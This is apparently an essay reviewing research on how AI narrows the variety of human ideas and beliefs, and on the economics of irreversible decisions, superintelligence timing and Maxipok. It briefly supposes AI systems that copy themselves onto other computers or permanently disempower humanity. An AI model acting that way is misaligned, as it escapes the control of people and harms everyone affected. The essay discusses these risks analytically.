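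*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment in a more direct test with human writers. Ten AI personas generated 300 story plots. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone, with some sign of greater variety among writers who saw just one plot. This suggests that the earlier convergence came partly from giving every writer ideas from the same source with the same instructions.

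There is also evidence of limits to how much prompts can increase variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a comparison in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than collections of human texts, even when researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety. A prompt that keeps ten stories varied may therefore fail to do so for ten thousand. But an AI company could vary its prompts automatically, so at least part of the loss looks easy to correct.

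### A feedback loop between people and AI

People's beliefs matter more to the long-run future than their metaphors. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that AI learns beliefs from people, repeats them back with added authority, and then learns them again in a stronger form. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. The people keep taking noisy measurements and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their reports, giving each a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and sends back the result, which each person weights by λ<sub>2</sub>. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it partly consists of what they told it, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the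 cycle repeats.

Each round trip multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>. If this factor is less than 1, the borrowed confidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence builds up only at a steady rate. The errors in people's early measurements then outweigh everything they learn later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

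With 100 people, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. With a million, weights of just over 0.001 would be enough. A popular chatbot wouldn't necessarily cross that threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. The model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking, and anything the AI learns independently of its users. And the theorem shows only that the group will miss the exact truth, not by how much, so a group that settled on 10.01 when the answer was 10 would count as locked in to a false belief.

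Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using a small language model to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds, such as that population decline is good for future generations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated people's views clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic by the end. But the prompts told these simulated people to consult the authority and how much to trust it, so the result is poor evidence of how stubborn real people would be.

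The real-world data come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips of the branches and general ones near the trunk. Their measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far towards the trunk you have to go before two randomly chosen concepts share a branch. If the tree has T concepts, and the smallest branch containing both has B, then

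diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, if every pair shared a branch of 100, T/B would be 100 and the score would be 0.5. Unlike a simple count of topics, this measure treats two related concepts as closer than two unrelated ones.

Qiu and colleagues found that the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model. They also checked the dates when WildChat switched to a new version of either model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of these dates would suggest that the new version contributed to it. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. When they followed the most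 active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, new versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

They describe this as early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at certain tasks and attract more questions about them, without any feedback loop. The measure also tracks what people talk about, not what they believe. Measured diversity would fall if everyone started arguing about immigration, even if their opinions moved further apart, and it might not fall if everyone came to agree about immigration but kept talking about as many subjects as before.

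### What scientists choose to study

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They then placed the papers in an embedding space and measured the "knowledge extent" of random batches, roughly the diameter of the region each batch covers.

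The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and more than 70% of over two hundred subfields showed the same pattern. AI papers were also less evenly spread over topics. A topic's popularity or funding did little to explain whether scientists used AI to study it, but the amount of available data did seem to matter. This makes sense because machine learning usually needs plenty of data, and there is little data on some important questions, such as how a natural phenomenon first arose.

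Hao and colleagues conclude that AI shrinks the range of topics that science studies, but their measurement does not establish this. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science with AI and science without it. Adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one does not make the broad one narrower, so science as a whole would lose topics only if scientists gave up other work to do AI research.

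Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. If these rewards draw people away from questions with little data, science could narrow in the way Hao and colleagues fear. But they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their evidence comes from the decades before large language models. They also found that the work citing a typical AI paper covers a range of topics 3.46% wider than the work citing other papers, which is some evidence against narrowing. However, the papers that build on the same AI study cite each other 22% less, so more of them may be duplicating work without knowing it.

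AI can also open up neglected topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, after hundreds of thousands of its predictions were released in July 2021. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure increased by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. One way to reconcile this with the larger study is that tools that need data attract scientists to well-studied subjects, while AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none. If so, AI's effect on the range of science depends a good deal on which tools people build.

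### Does less variety now mean fewer futures later?

None of these studies measured the range of futures that humanity can still reach. The variety of a country's novels, for example, doesn't show whether its people can still remove their rulers. Today's loss of variety would permanently narrow humanity's future only if it affected something that shapes the long run, lasted, spread to institutions and went uncorrected.

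Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students to test whether any loss of variety lasts after people stop using ChatGPT. On the first day, everyone worked without it, and answers were about equally similar within each of the two groups. For the next five days, 31 of the students used ChatGPT to think of unusual uses for objects and to solve product-design problems, while the other 30 worked without it. The students with ChatGPT did better, but they had lost most of their advantage by the seventh day, when no one used it. A month after the experiment, all the students listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT. Answers were more alike among those who had used it before, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 among those who had not.

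The benefit mostly disappeared while the sameness remained. This is the most worrying result of any of these experiments, but it rests on a few dozen students and a single task at the end. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but it may overstate the strength of the evidence. Thirty-one students form 465 pairs, and pairs that share a student are not independent, so the p-value would be too low if the test treated them as independent. The experiment is worth repeating with thousands of people, followed for years.

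*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports another after-effect. People who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. This finding concerns skill and effort, but a loss of variety could be harder to reverse if people stopped trying to think of their own answers. After-effects may also matter less than they seem to, because many people will never stop using AI. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) says that over a billion people have already adopted language models, most commonly for writing, editing and generating ideas. For those who keep using them, it matters more whether the models' output becomes more varied.

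The study of 41.3 million papers comes closest to testing whether this narrowing spreads to institutions, because science is an institution with its own journals, careers and rewards. But it didn't examine what happened when journals or funding bodies began using AI in their decisions. Qiu and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that science might drift towards whatever language models favour if authors and reviewers both rely on them. Someone could test this by comparing funding bodies that adopt AI screening in different years, and checking whether the range of projects each one supports shrinks afterwards.

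The feedback-loop model shows that people can fail to correct a loss of variety if they trust AI enough and don't realise that it is repeating their own views. None of the experiments shows that real people are in that position. The work on prompts and personas suggests that correction is technically possible, but it doesn't show that anyone will do it. A writer gets a better story from the usual AI idea, and a scientist gets more citations from a popular topic, so neither has much reason to prevent a loss of variety that affects everyone.

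Qiu and colleagues propose a better test, in which a browser extension would randomly change the answers some people get from chatbots. If the extension gave one group more varied answers for a year, researchers could see whether that group's views stayed more varied than everyone else's, and whether the difference lasted after they switched the extension off. They could also tell some users that their answers were becoming more alike, and see whether those users did anything about it.

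## When is it worth keeping a choice open, and for whom?

A writer who notices that AI has made everyone's stories alike can change the prompt, but a government that has handed its army to AI may not be able to regain control of it. When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting can be better even if acting now looks good on average. Economists studying forests explained why in the 1970s.

### What waiting can buy

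Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it when nobody knows how much people will value it later. If people preserve it, they can still build when it turns out to matter little, but if they build, they can't bring it back when it turns out to matter a great deal. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

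Such planners leave out quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the consequences are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and people can learn more before they have to decide. People could try a commitment that they could undo, and waiting without learning anything would leave them with the same uncertainty later.

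Suppose a government can deploy a powerful new technology that nobody could withdraw afterwards. It has a 60% chance of turning out well, worth 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, worth −80. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28. Never deploying it has a value of 0, so a planner who compares these two options would go ahead.

Suppose that waiting a few years would reduce the payoff by 5 and reveal which case holds. The government would then deploy the technology only if it was going to turn out well, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55. If the government waited but learned nothing, it would deploy anyway and get 28 − 5 = 23. The difference, 55 − 23 = 32, is the quasi-option value, and it equals the average loss that learning prevents (0.4 × 80). The government has reason to want this information even though the technology will probably turn out well.

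The advantage of waiting can still disappear. If the good opportunity has probability r of vanishing in the meantime, waiting is worth 55 − 60r, which is better than 28 only if r is below 0.45. Now suppose the opportunity is certain to last, but the people who make the later decision act on what they learn with probability q and otherwise deploy regardless. Waiting is then worth 23 + 32q, which is better than 28 only if q is above about 0.16.

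Each of these limits leaves plenty of room for waiting, but together they leave much less. With both problems at once, waiting is worth 23 − 60r + 32q, so q has to exceed (5 + 60r)/32:

| Chance that the good opportunity vanishes | How likely later choosers must be to act on what they learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 45% | 100% |

The example also assumes that people who wait will get the information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed people learn the consequences over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is doubtful for AI, because people may discover some of its effects only by using it. If the government could learn nothing without deploying, waiting would be worth 23 and the government should go ahead.

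A small trial might solve this problem. If the government deployed the technology at a tenth of the full scale and learned as much, it would get a tenth of 28 from the trial and nine tenths of 55 from the rest, or about 52 in total. But this works only if a trial at a tenth of the scale can do no more than a tenth of the harm, which is roughly true of a drug given to a few volunteers but might be false of an AI system that could copy itself onto other computers.

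Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but economists have disagreed about how far it extends to choices about how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than people had generally recognised. It fails, however, when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. This could be a serious exception for AI, because some of the people who would have to wait for its benefits are dying.

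### Bostrom's reasons for keeping options alive

Bostrom had the same idea in mind in 2013 when he argued for preserving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He gave four things that humanity would need:

- far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement;
- a far greater ability to solve problems that need global coordination;
- far more technology and physical resources;
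- values that the process of getting there has not corrupted.

In the example, better judgement improves what people learn by waiting. Coordination and uncorrupted values make them more likely to act on what they learn, and technology gives them more to choose from. So a long delay is not enough. If people waited fifty years and became no wiser and no better at working together, they would have given up the benefits of acting sooner to keep an option they could not use.

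Bostrom does not want humanity to stand still either. He compares its present state to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could hover to save fuel and stay up longer, but it would still crash when the fuel ran out, so its best policy may be to burn fuel faster and get into space. A temporary ban on AI could likewise destroy the options it was meant to protect if nobody ever managed to lift it. In the example, r includes this danger.

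The order of developments matters too. Bostrom imagines an invention that gives very many people immense destructive power, with no defence against it. A civilisation that made it before learning to coordinate might be bound to destroy itself. He thinks humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons need material that is rare and expensive to make.

This is a good argument against making irreversible choices in ignorance. It is less convincing as a reason to expect better choices later, because humanity could meet three of the conditions and fail the fourth. A civilisation with more knowledge, better coordination and far more power but worse values would be more dangerous than the present one. Bostrom himself says it isn't obvious how best to achieve all four.

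### Deaths during the wait

In the same paper, Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years "brief" because, on the view he was considering, it matters most that humanity eventually puts most of the resources it can reach to good use. But a thirty-year delay would last for the rest of a 70-year-old's life.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up that second point of view by adopting a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only what is good or bad for people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to playing Russian roulette. His models allow for progress in safety, a better quality of life after success, and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. They suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe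 is often worth accepting.

An example with invented numbers shows how a calculation can lead to that conclusion. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 if it succeeds, because it cures ageing. If it fails, she dies at once. Launching it raises her life expectancy if the chance of failure is below 96%. If she values her remaining life by the square root of its length, so that later years count for less, the limit is still 80%.

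But this compares launching now with never launching, which is the same mistake that the government's planner made. She could also launch later. Suppose that the risk of failure is 20% today, that success is still worth about 1,000 years whenever it comes, and that she has a 1% chance of dying in any given year before the launch. Waiting a year is good for her if it reduces the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. With a different annual chance of losing the benefit, the answer changes enormously:

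| Whose benefit counts | Loss from waiting one year | Fall in risk that would justify it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A frail person with a 5% chance of dying each year | 5% | 4.2 |
| A person with a 1% chance of dying each year | 1% | 0.8 |
| A young person with a 0.1% chance of dying each year | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | One billionth | 0.00000008 |

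People who agree about every fact could therefore disagree about whether to wait. Almost any improvement in safety justifies waiting a year under the last row's way of counting, but the frail person should wait only if researchers are making very fast progress on safety.

Other dangers reduce how long even the most patient person should wait. If humanity had a 0.01% chance each year of dying out from a cause that a successful superintelligence would remove, the figure in the last row would be 0.008 points, about a hundred thousand times its current value. That is still a hundredth of what the woman in the example needs. So someone who cares mainly about future generations has little reason to worry about the lost year itself, but good reason to ask what else could go wrong during it.

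Bostrom describes the best plan under many settings of his models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Developers would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The pause would make sense if researchers could make the most progress once they had the system itself to study. Developers would end it when another year of waiting no longer reduced the risk by enough. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the timetable further.

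When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he wrote that he had left out the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, and that anyone who wanted the best timeline overall would have to consider other important factors. In a discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. A critic in that discussion expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for speed anyway.

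In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so a long delay might well deprive him of his chance of a much longer life. But he worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Someone who thinks the risk is high, and that more time would greatly reduce it, can reject haste for entirely selfish reasons.

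The comparison with surgery also ignores consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would rather have lived out their 40 years. Adding up everyone's expected years of life does not show that the company had the right to do this.

### Growth against extinction

Delay would also cost people wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect that output could then grow nearly as fast as the supply of computing power, which has historically risen by 20 to 30% a year. An economy that grows by 25% a year is about nine times as large after a decade, while one that grows by 3% is about a third larger.

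They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for such growth. A planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop this kind of AI at all if some of the risk could not be removed. They find only one assumption that overturns this result, which is that extra consumption can make a year of life better without limit. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety.

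The limit matters because it caps the risk of extinction the planner should accept in exchange for growth. Suppose a year at today's standard of living is worth 10, and being dead is worth 0. If no amount of wealth could make a year worth more than 12, the planner should never accept more than a one-in-six chance of extinction, however fast the economy grew. If instead each doubling of consumption added 1, ten doublings would justify a risk of up to 50%, and ninety would justify up to 90%.

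This helps explain why Growiec and Prettner are so much more cautious than Bostrom. Extra wealth makes each year of life better, but most people would agree that each addition helps less than the last. A cure for ageing adds years, so its value can keep growing even if there is a limit to how good one year can be. The strongest reason for haste is therefore that AI might save lives, but nobody has yet shown that AI can deliver the medical benefits this would require.

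Growiec and Prettner's results support spending on safety more clearly than they support delay. A planner can fund safety research without putting off the benefits of AI. Their study compares futures with and without this kind of AI, so it does not settle whether five more years of research would be worth five more years of waiting. Their planner also acts for the whole of humanity, which nobody in the real world can do.

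### When someone else will not wait

A company that holds back may lose its market to a rival. Humanity need not lose anything in that case, because it still gets the technology. Suppose a company would receive 10 of the 100 if the technology turned out well and bear 2 of the 80 if it turned out badly, and waiting would cost it 0.5. Deploying now is worth 5.2 to the company. Waiting is worth 5.5 − 6r, where r is the chance that a rival takes the market, so the company will deploy now if r is above 5%.

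Humanity should be much more patient. Suppose a rival might deploy the technology while the company waits, without finding out whether it is safe. If the rival's version were as likely to turn out well as the company's, the public would still gain from the company's restraint unless the chance of the rival deploying was above 84%. If the rival were careless and its version had only a 40% chance of turning out well, that limit would fall to about 40%.

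So "someone else will do it anyway" is sometimes a good argument, but the competitor has to be very likely to act, or likely enough to act and considerably more dangerous. A company has every reason to believe that its rivals are both likely to act and more dangerous.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds a similar gap between private and public interests. In the model, a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. Suppose a company would deploy if the risk were below 30%, but the risk is 35%, so it waits. If a new technique cuts the risk to 25%, the company deploys, and everyone else faces a 25% risk that they did not face before.

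Growiec and Prettner think restraint would also be hard to keep up. Firms that left decisions to people would be slower than firms that left them to AI, and an unused opportunity would always tempt someone. If they are right, the option to wait loses value the longer people try to hold it, because a careless rival is more likely to appear and people are more likely to change their minds.

### Does survival keep the choice open?

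MacAskill has put forward a broader version of the option-value argument. If humanity survives, its descendants can decide whether the future is worth having, and they will know more than people do now. Extinction would remove that choice. So even someone who doubts that the future will be good should want to prevent extinction.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, examine one form of this argument, in which later generations could choose not to settle space if they concluded that doing so would be bad. They see some merit in it because people today reject many of their ancestors' moral views, and today's views will probably look just as mistaken to later generations, who should also understand the universe better. Even someone who cares about only one thing might get more of it by deferring to much more capable people who care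 about that thing and two others.

But later generations would need more than knowledge to turn down space settlement for moral reasons. They would also need good values, a willingness to give up large profits, and enough coordination to stop any single group from setting out alone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that people who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly decently if they went ahead. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by malicious or indifferent people or machines, who would not use the option to turn settlement down. Overall, Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the option's value to be fairly moderate.

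They illustrate this with made-up values for settling space. Someone is unsure whether they would, after careful thought, care mainly about preventing suffering or take a balanced view that also values creating good lives. They are equally unsure whether good or indifferent actors will be in control:

| | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering comes first | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
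| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the option raises the expected value from −3.75 to −1.25, a gain of 2.5. If whoever was in control always refrained when settlement would be bad, the expected value would be 25. Survival alone therefore provides less than a tenth of the gain from a perfectly used option.

The option's value depends heavily on the −10. If well-meaning people could do as much harm by mistake as indifferent ones do through neglect, that figure would be −100 and the option would be worth 25. So anyone who expects the worst futures to come from honest moral error should find the argument much stronger than someone who expects them to come from selfishness or a loss of control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise say that option value is higher for people whose doubts about the future are mainly moral.

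A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, takes the objection further by applying it to s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. People in a future with that much suffering would be very unlikely to have both the power and the wish to stop it, since a society that had both would probably not have become so terrible. The post recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, and does not recommend making extinction more likely.

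The post quotes two researchers who give reasons for this. Lukas Gloor argues that relying on later reflection helps only if thoughtful, altruistic people control the future, in which case most of the bad futures have already been avoided. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that space settlers might be too far apart to coordinate, and that AI that permanently disempowered people could also cause s-risks. In both of DiGiovanni's cases, humanity or something that came from it survives, but nobody can make the choice that was supposed to justify survival.

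This can change which choice is better in the government example. Only how often later choosers listen when the technology is bad matters, because they would deploy a good technology anyway. Suppose they act on what they learn 80% of the time if the technology is good but only 5% of the time if it is bad. On average they listen half the time, well above the 16% needed to justify waiting. But waiting is worth only 23 + 32 × 0.05 = 24.6, which is less than deploying now. This could easily happen if the technology was bad because it gave a small group enough power to ignore any warning.

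Even so, Gloor says that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so, because later generations may discover something that changes how everyone should think about suffering. That seems a fair judgement. The objection shows that survival does not safeguard against the worst futures, but most people also have other reasons to want humanity to survive.

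One reader complained that the post's title would make people think keeping options open never works. The complaint is reasonable, because the post's objection applies much less to a decision people can still make today about deploying AI. The people who would use that option are alive now and do not live in a dystopia. They may be selfish or badly coordinated, but anyone can observe their behaviour, unlike that of a civilisation thousands of years away.

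### Whose options?

Another commenter on the post argued that option value is most reassuring when you are the one who gets to choose, and humanity as a whole might choose very differently than you would. The commenter imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The machines are keeping their options open, but this doesn't help anyone else.

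One person can also gain control over the future at others' expense. Suppose nine people choose between two futures by majority vote, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Any one of them decides the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time. If one of them seizes power, his chance of deciding the result rises from 27% to 100%, and everyone else's falls to zero. The group can still reach both futures, so counting only humanity's options would miss this change.

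If a dictator of this kind also controlled the technology in the earlier example, he would have more options than anyone in history, but his subjects would have no say in how he used them and no reason to welcome a delay. Suppose the technology would help him watch his subjects, so it is worth 10 to him whether it turns out well or badly for them. He might wait, study the evidence carefully, learn that the technology would be terrible for the public, and deploy it anyway. The delay would lower the public's expected value by 5, from 28 to 23.

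Having more people hold the option is not always better. Bostrom's conditions include coordination as well as uncorrupted values, and a choice is hard to keep open when many people can each make it alone. Suppose several laboratories could each deploy the technology, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back if it turns out to be dangerous. With ten laboratories, there is a 35% chance that they all hold back, and waiting is still worthwhile. With twenty, the chance is 12%, below the 16% needed for waiting to be worthwhile.

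The twenty laboratories could agree not to deploy unless all of them consent, which would make a dangerous deployment very unlikely. But if each had a 90% chance of consenting to a good technology, there would be an 88% chance that at least one refused and the public lost the benefit. That is far above the 45% at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

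## Do possible futures divide into good and worthless, or form a continuous range?

An agreement that stops laboratories from deploying a dangerous technology may also deprive humanity of a useful one. Whether the agreement is worthwhile depends on how much permanent losses matter when they fall short of catastrophe. If nearly all long-run futures are either wonderful or close to worthless, avoiding the worthless ones is almost all that matters. If their value varies continuously, permanently losing 5% of the future's value also matters, and could outweigh a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

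Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, fits the view that possible futures divide into good and worthless. The name is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", and an OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who follows the rule ranks actions by how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe and ignores differences among OK outcomes.

Bostrom described Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best. In 2013 he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in value, Maxipok works less well and people need a more complicated calculation. He thought extinction was a clear-cut case, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. But he allowed that humanity's values and its ability to coordinate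 might affect the long-run outcome by degrees.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare each action with a baseline in which people simply waste the time or money they control, and they split the difference in expected value into two parts:

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

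- ΔEV<sub>x</sub> is the amount by which action x raises expected value above the baseline, b.
- P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under the action and under the baseline.
- K<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future under each, if no catastrophe happens.

If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action's expected value is P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> and the baseline's is P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>. The formula is the difference between them, with P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>b</sub> added and subtracted. MacAskill and Assadi call the first part existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second part trajectory impact, because it comes from changing how good the future is without one.

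They apply this to a case called Strong World Government, in which small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. There is a 1% risk that the groups will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

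Let the future be worth K<sub>b</sub> = 100 if humanity survives without the government. The government lowers that value to K<sub>x</sub> = 95 but raises the probability of survival from P<sub>b</sub> = 0.99 to P<sub>x</sub> = 1. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a total of −4. Anyone who followed Maxipok would set up the government and leave the future worse, because a 5% loss is far below any threshold that Greaves considers for an existential catastrophe and so doesn't count under the rule.

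The result depends on details that the case leaves out. If the 1% risk returned every century and only the government could remove it, after six centuries the government would have prevented a 5.9% chance of extinction, and the bargain would start to look worthwhile. The meaning of a 5% loss also matters. If the government had a 5% chance of ruining the future completely and otherwise did no harm, the expected loss would be the same. But Maxipok would give the right answer, because the government would raise the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 5%. The rule fails only when the future is likely to become moderately worse and stay that way.

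Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for the claim that such losses hardly ever happen. Under Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or very high, and nothing people do can move it out of those two clusters. Maxipok follows if people can also change the odds of landing in the bad cluster, and if differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two. For example, if every good future were worth between 99.5 and 100, a world government could lower the value of the future by at most half a point once humanity survived, which is less than the one point it would add by preventing extinction.

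### Would every good society end up in the same place?

Bostrom's remark about civilisations approaching the best path suggests one defence of Dichotomy. Perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal world dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might commit his resources to his present aims so that he couldn't redirect them if moral arguments later changed his mind. A society with less concentrated power could also miss the best path, because people might be selfish, mistaken about morality, or bound by earlier decisions.

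As people get richer, they might spend a larger share of their wealth on moral causes. MacAskill and Assadi consider people whose utility has the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit of x adds less utility than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same amount. Suppose a woman gets utility of ln(x) from spending on herself and y/1,000 from moral spending. She would spend her first 1,000 units on herself and everything beyond that on moral causes. With a budget of 500 she would spend nothing on moral causes, but with a budget of a million she would spend 99.9% on them. If the future is rich enough, even people with weak moral preferences might devote most of their resources to moral causes.

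A preference can be moral in this sense and still be badly mistaken. For example, someone might use a galaxy's resources to build temples to a favourite god. Selfish preferences can also be insatiable, since a person could want to keep collecting star systems. The desire to be the richest person alive is satisfied once you are the richest, but no amount of resources will satisfy a society in which many people want this.

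In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than some particular thing they already believe is right, would tend to agree once they had shared all their evidence. This is the most promising version of the defence, but it covers only those people, and dichotomy requires that nearly everyone with power converge or that nearly everyone fail to. Someone who wants temples whether or not temples are good has no reason to change course after losing an argument.

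### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

A second defence is that value has an upper limit, which makes a future close to the best easy to reach. In the version that MacAskill and Assadi discuss, the value of an outcome is V = f(Σv<sub>i</sub>), where v<sub>i</sub> is the wellbeing of person i, or zero if that person never exists, and f always increases but never exceeds some maximum. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, whose upper limit is 1. If total wellbeing is 3, the outcome is worth 0.995, and ten times as much wellbeing adds only about 0.5%. Nearly every future in which humanity flourished at all would be close to the maximum.

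This matches many people's intuitions. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives, with no war and very little suffering, even among animals. They would not trade it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the better future was.

However, the limit has to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already. If history so far had produced 3 units of wellbeing in the example, survival could add only 0.5%, and there would be little reason to make great sacrifices for it. The value of saving humanity would also depend on how many happy aliens exist, which seems irrelevant. If there were a great many, humans could change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a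 small range, so believing in the limit would make little difference to how someone acted.

Bad futures are harder to group together. If the whole solar system supported an enormous number of beings in excruciating pain, making this hell ten times larger would seem to make it many times worse, perhaps ten times worse, with no point at which further suffering stops mattering. Futures that contain suffering would then be spread over a huge range instead of forming a cluster.

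Survival would also become hard to defend. Humanity could in principle reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. If goodness came close to its limit in a single utopia, while suffering had no limit, the worst possible future would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best one was good. Even a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance of that future would make the expected value of survival negative, which is a very strange foundation for Maxipok. A defender could set a limit on badness too, but then futures would form three clusters instead of two, and Maxipok would not distinguish extinction from endless torture, since it treats both as "not OK".

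### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The last defence is that the best use of matter and energy may be so much better than any other that only a civilisation devoted to it would achieve much. This defence works even if value has no limit and societies don't converge. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium would be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. They take the claim to mean, roughly, that the best uses are over a thousand times as valuable, per unit of resources, as the average of all other likely uses with positive value.

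Whether possible futures divide into good and worthless depends on the things that future people are likely to make on purpose, not on all the ways matter could be arranged. Almost all of those arrangements are worthless, but almost none of them is a working car either, and General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence about those is thin and comes mostly from human experience:

- Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy.
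- In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.
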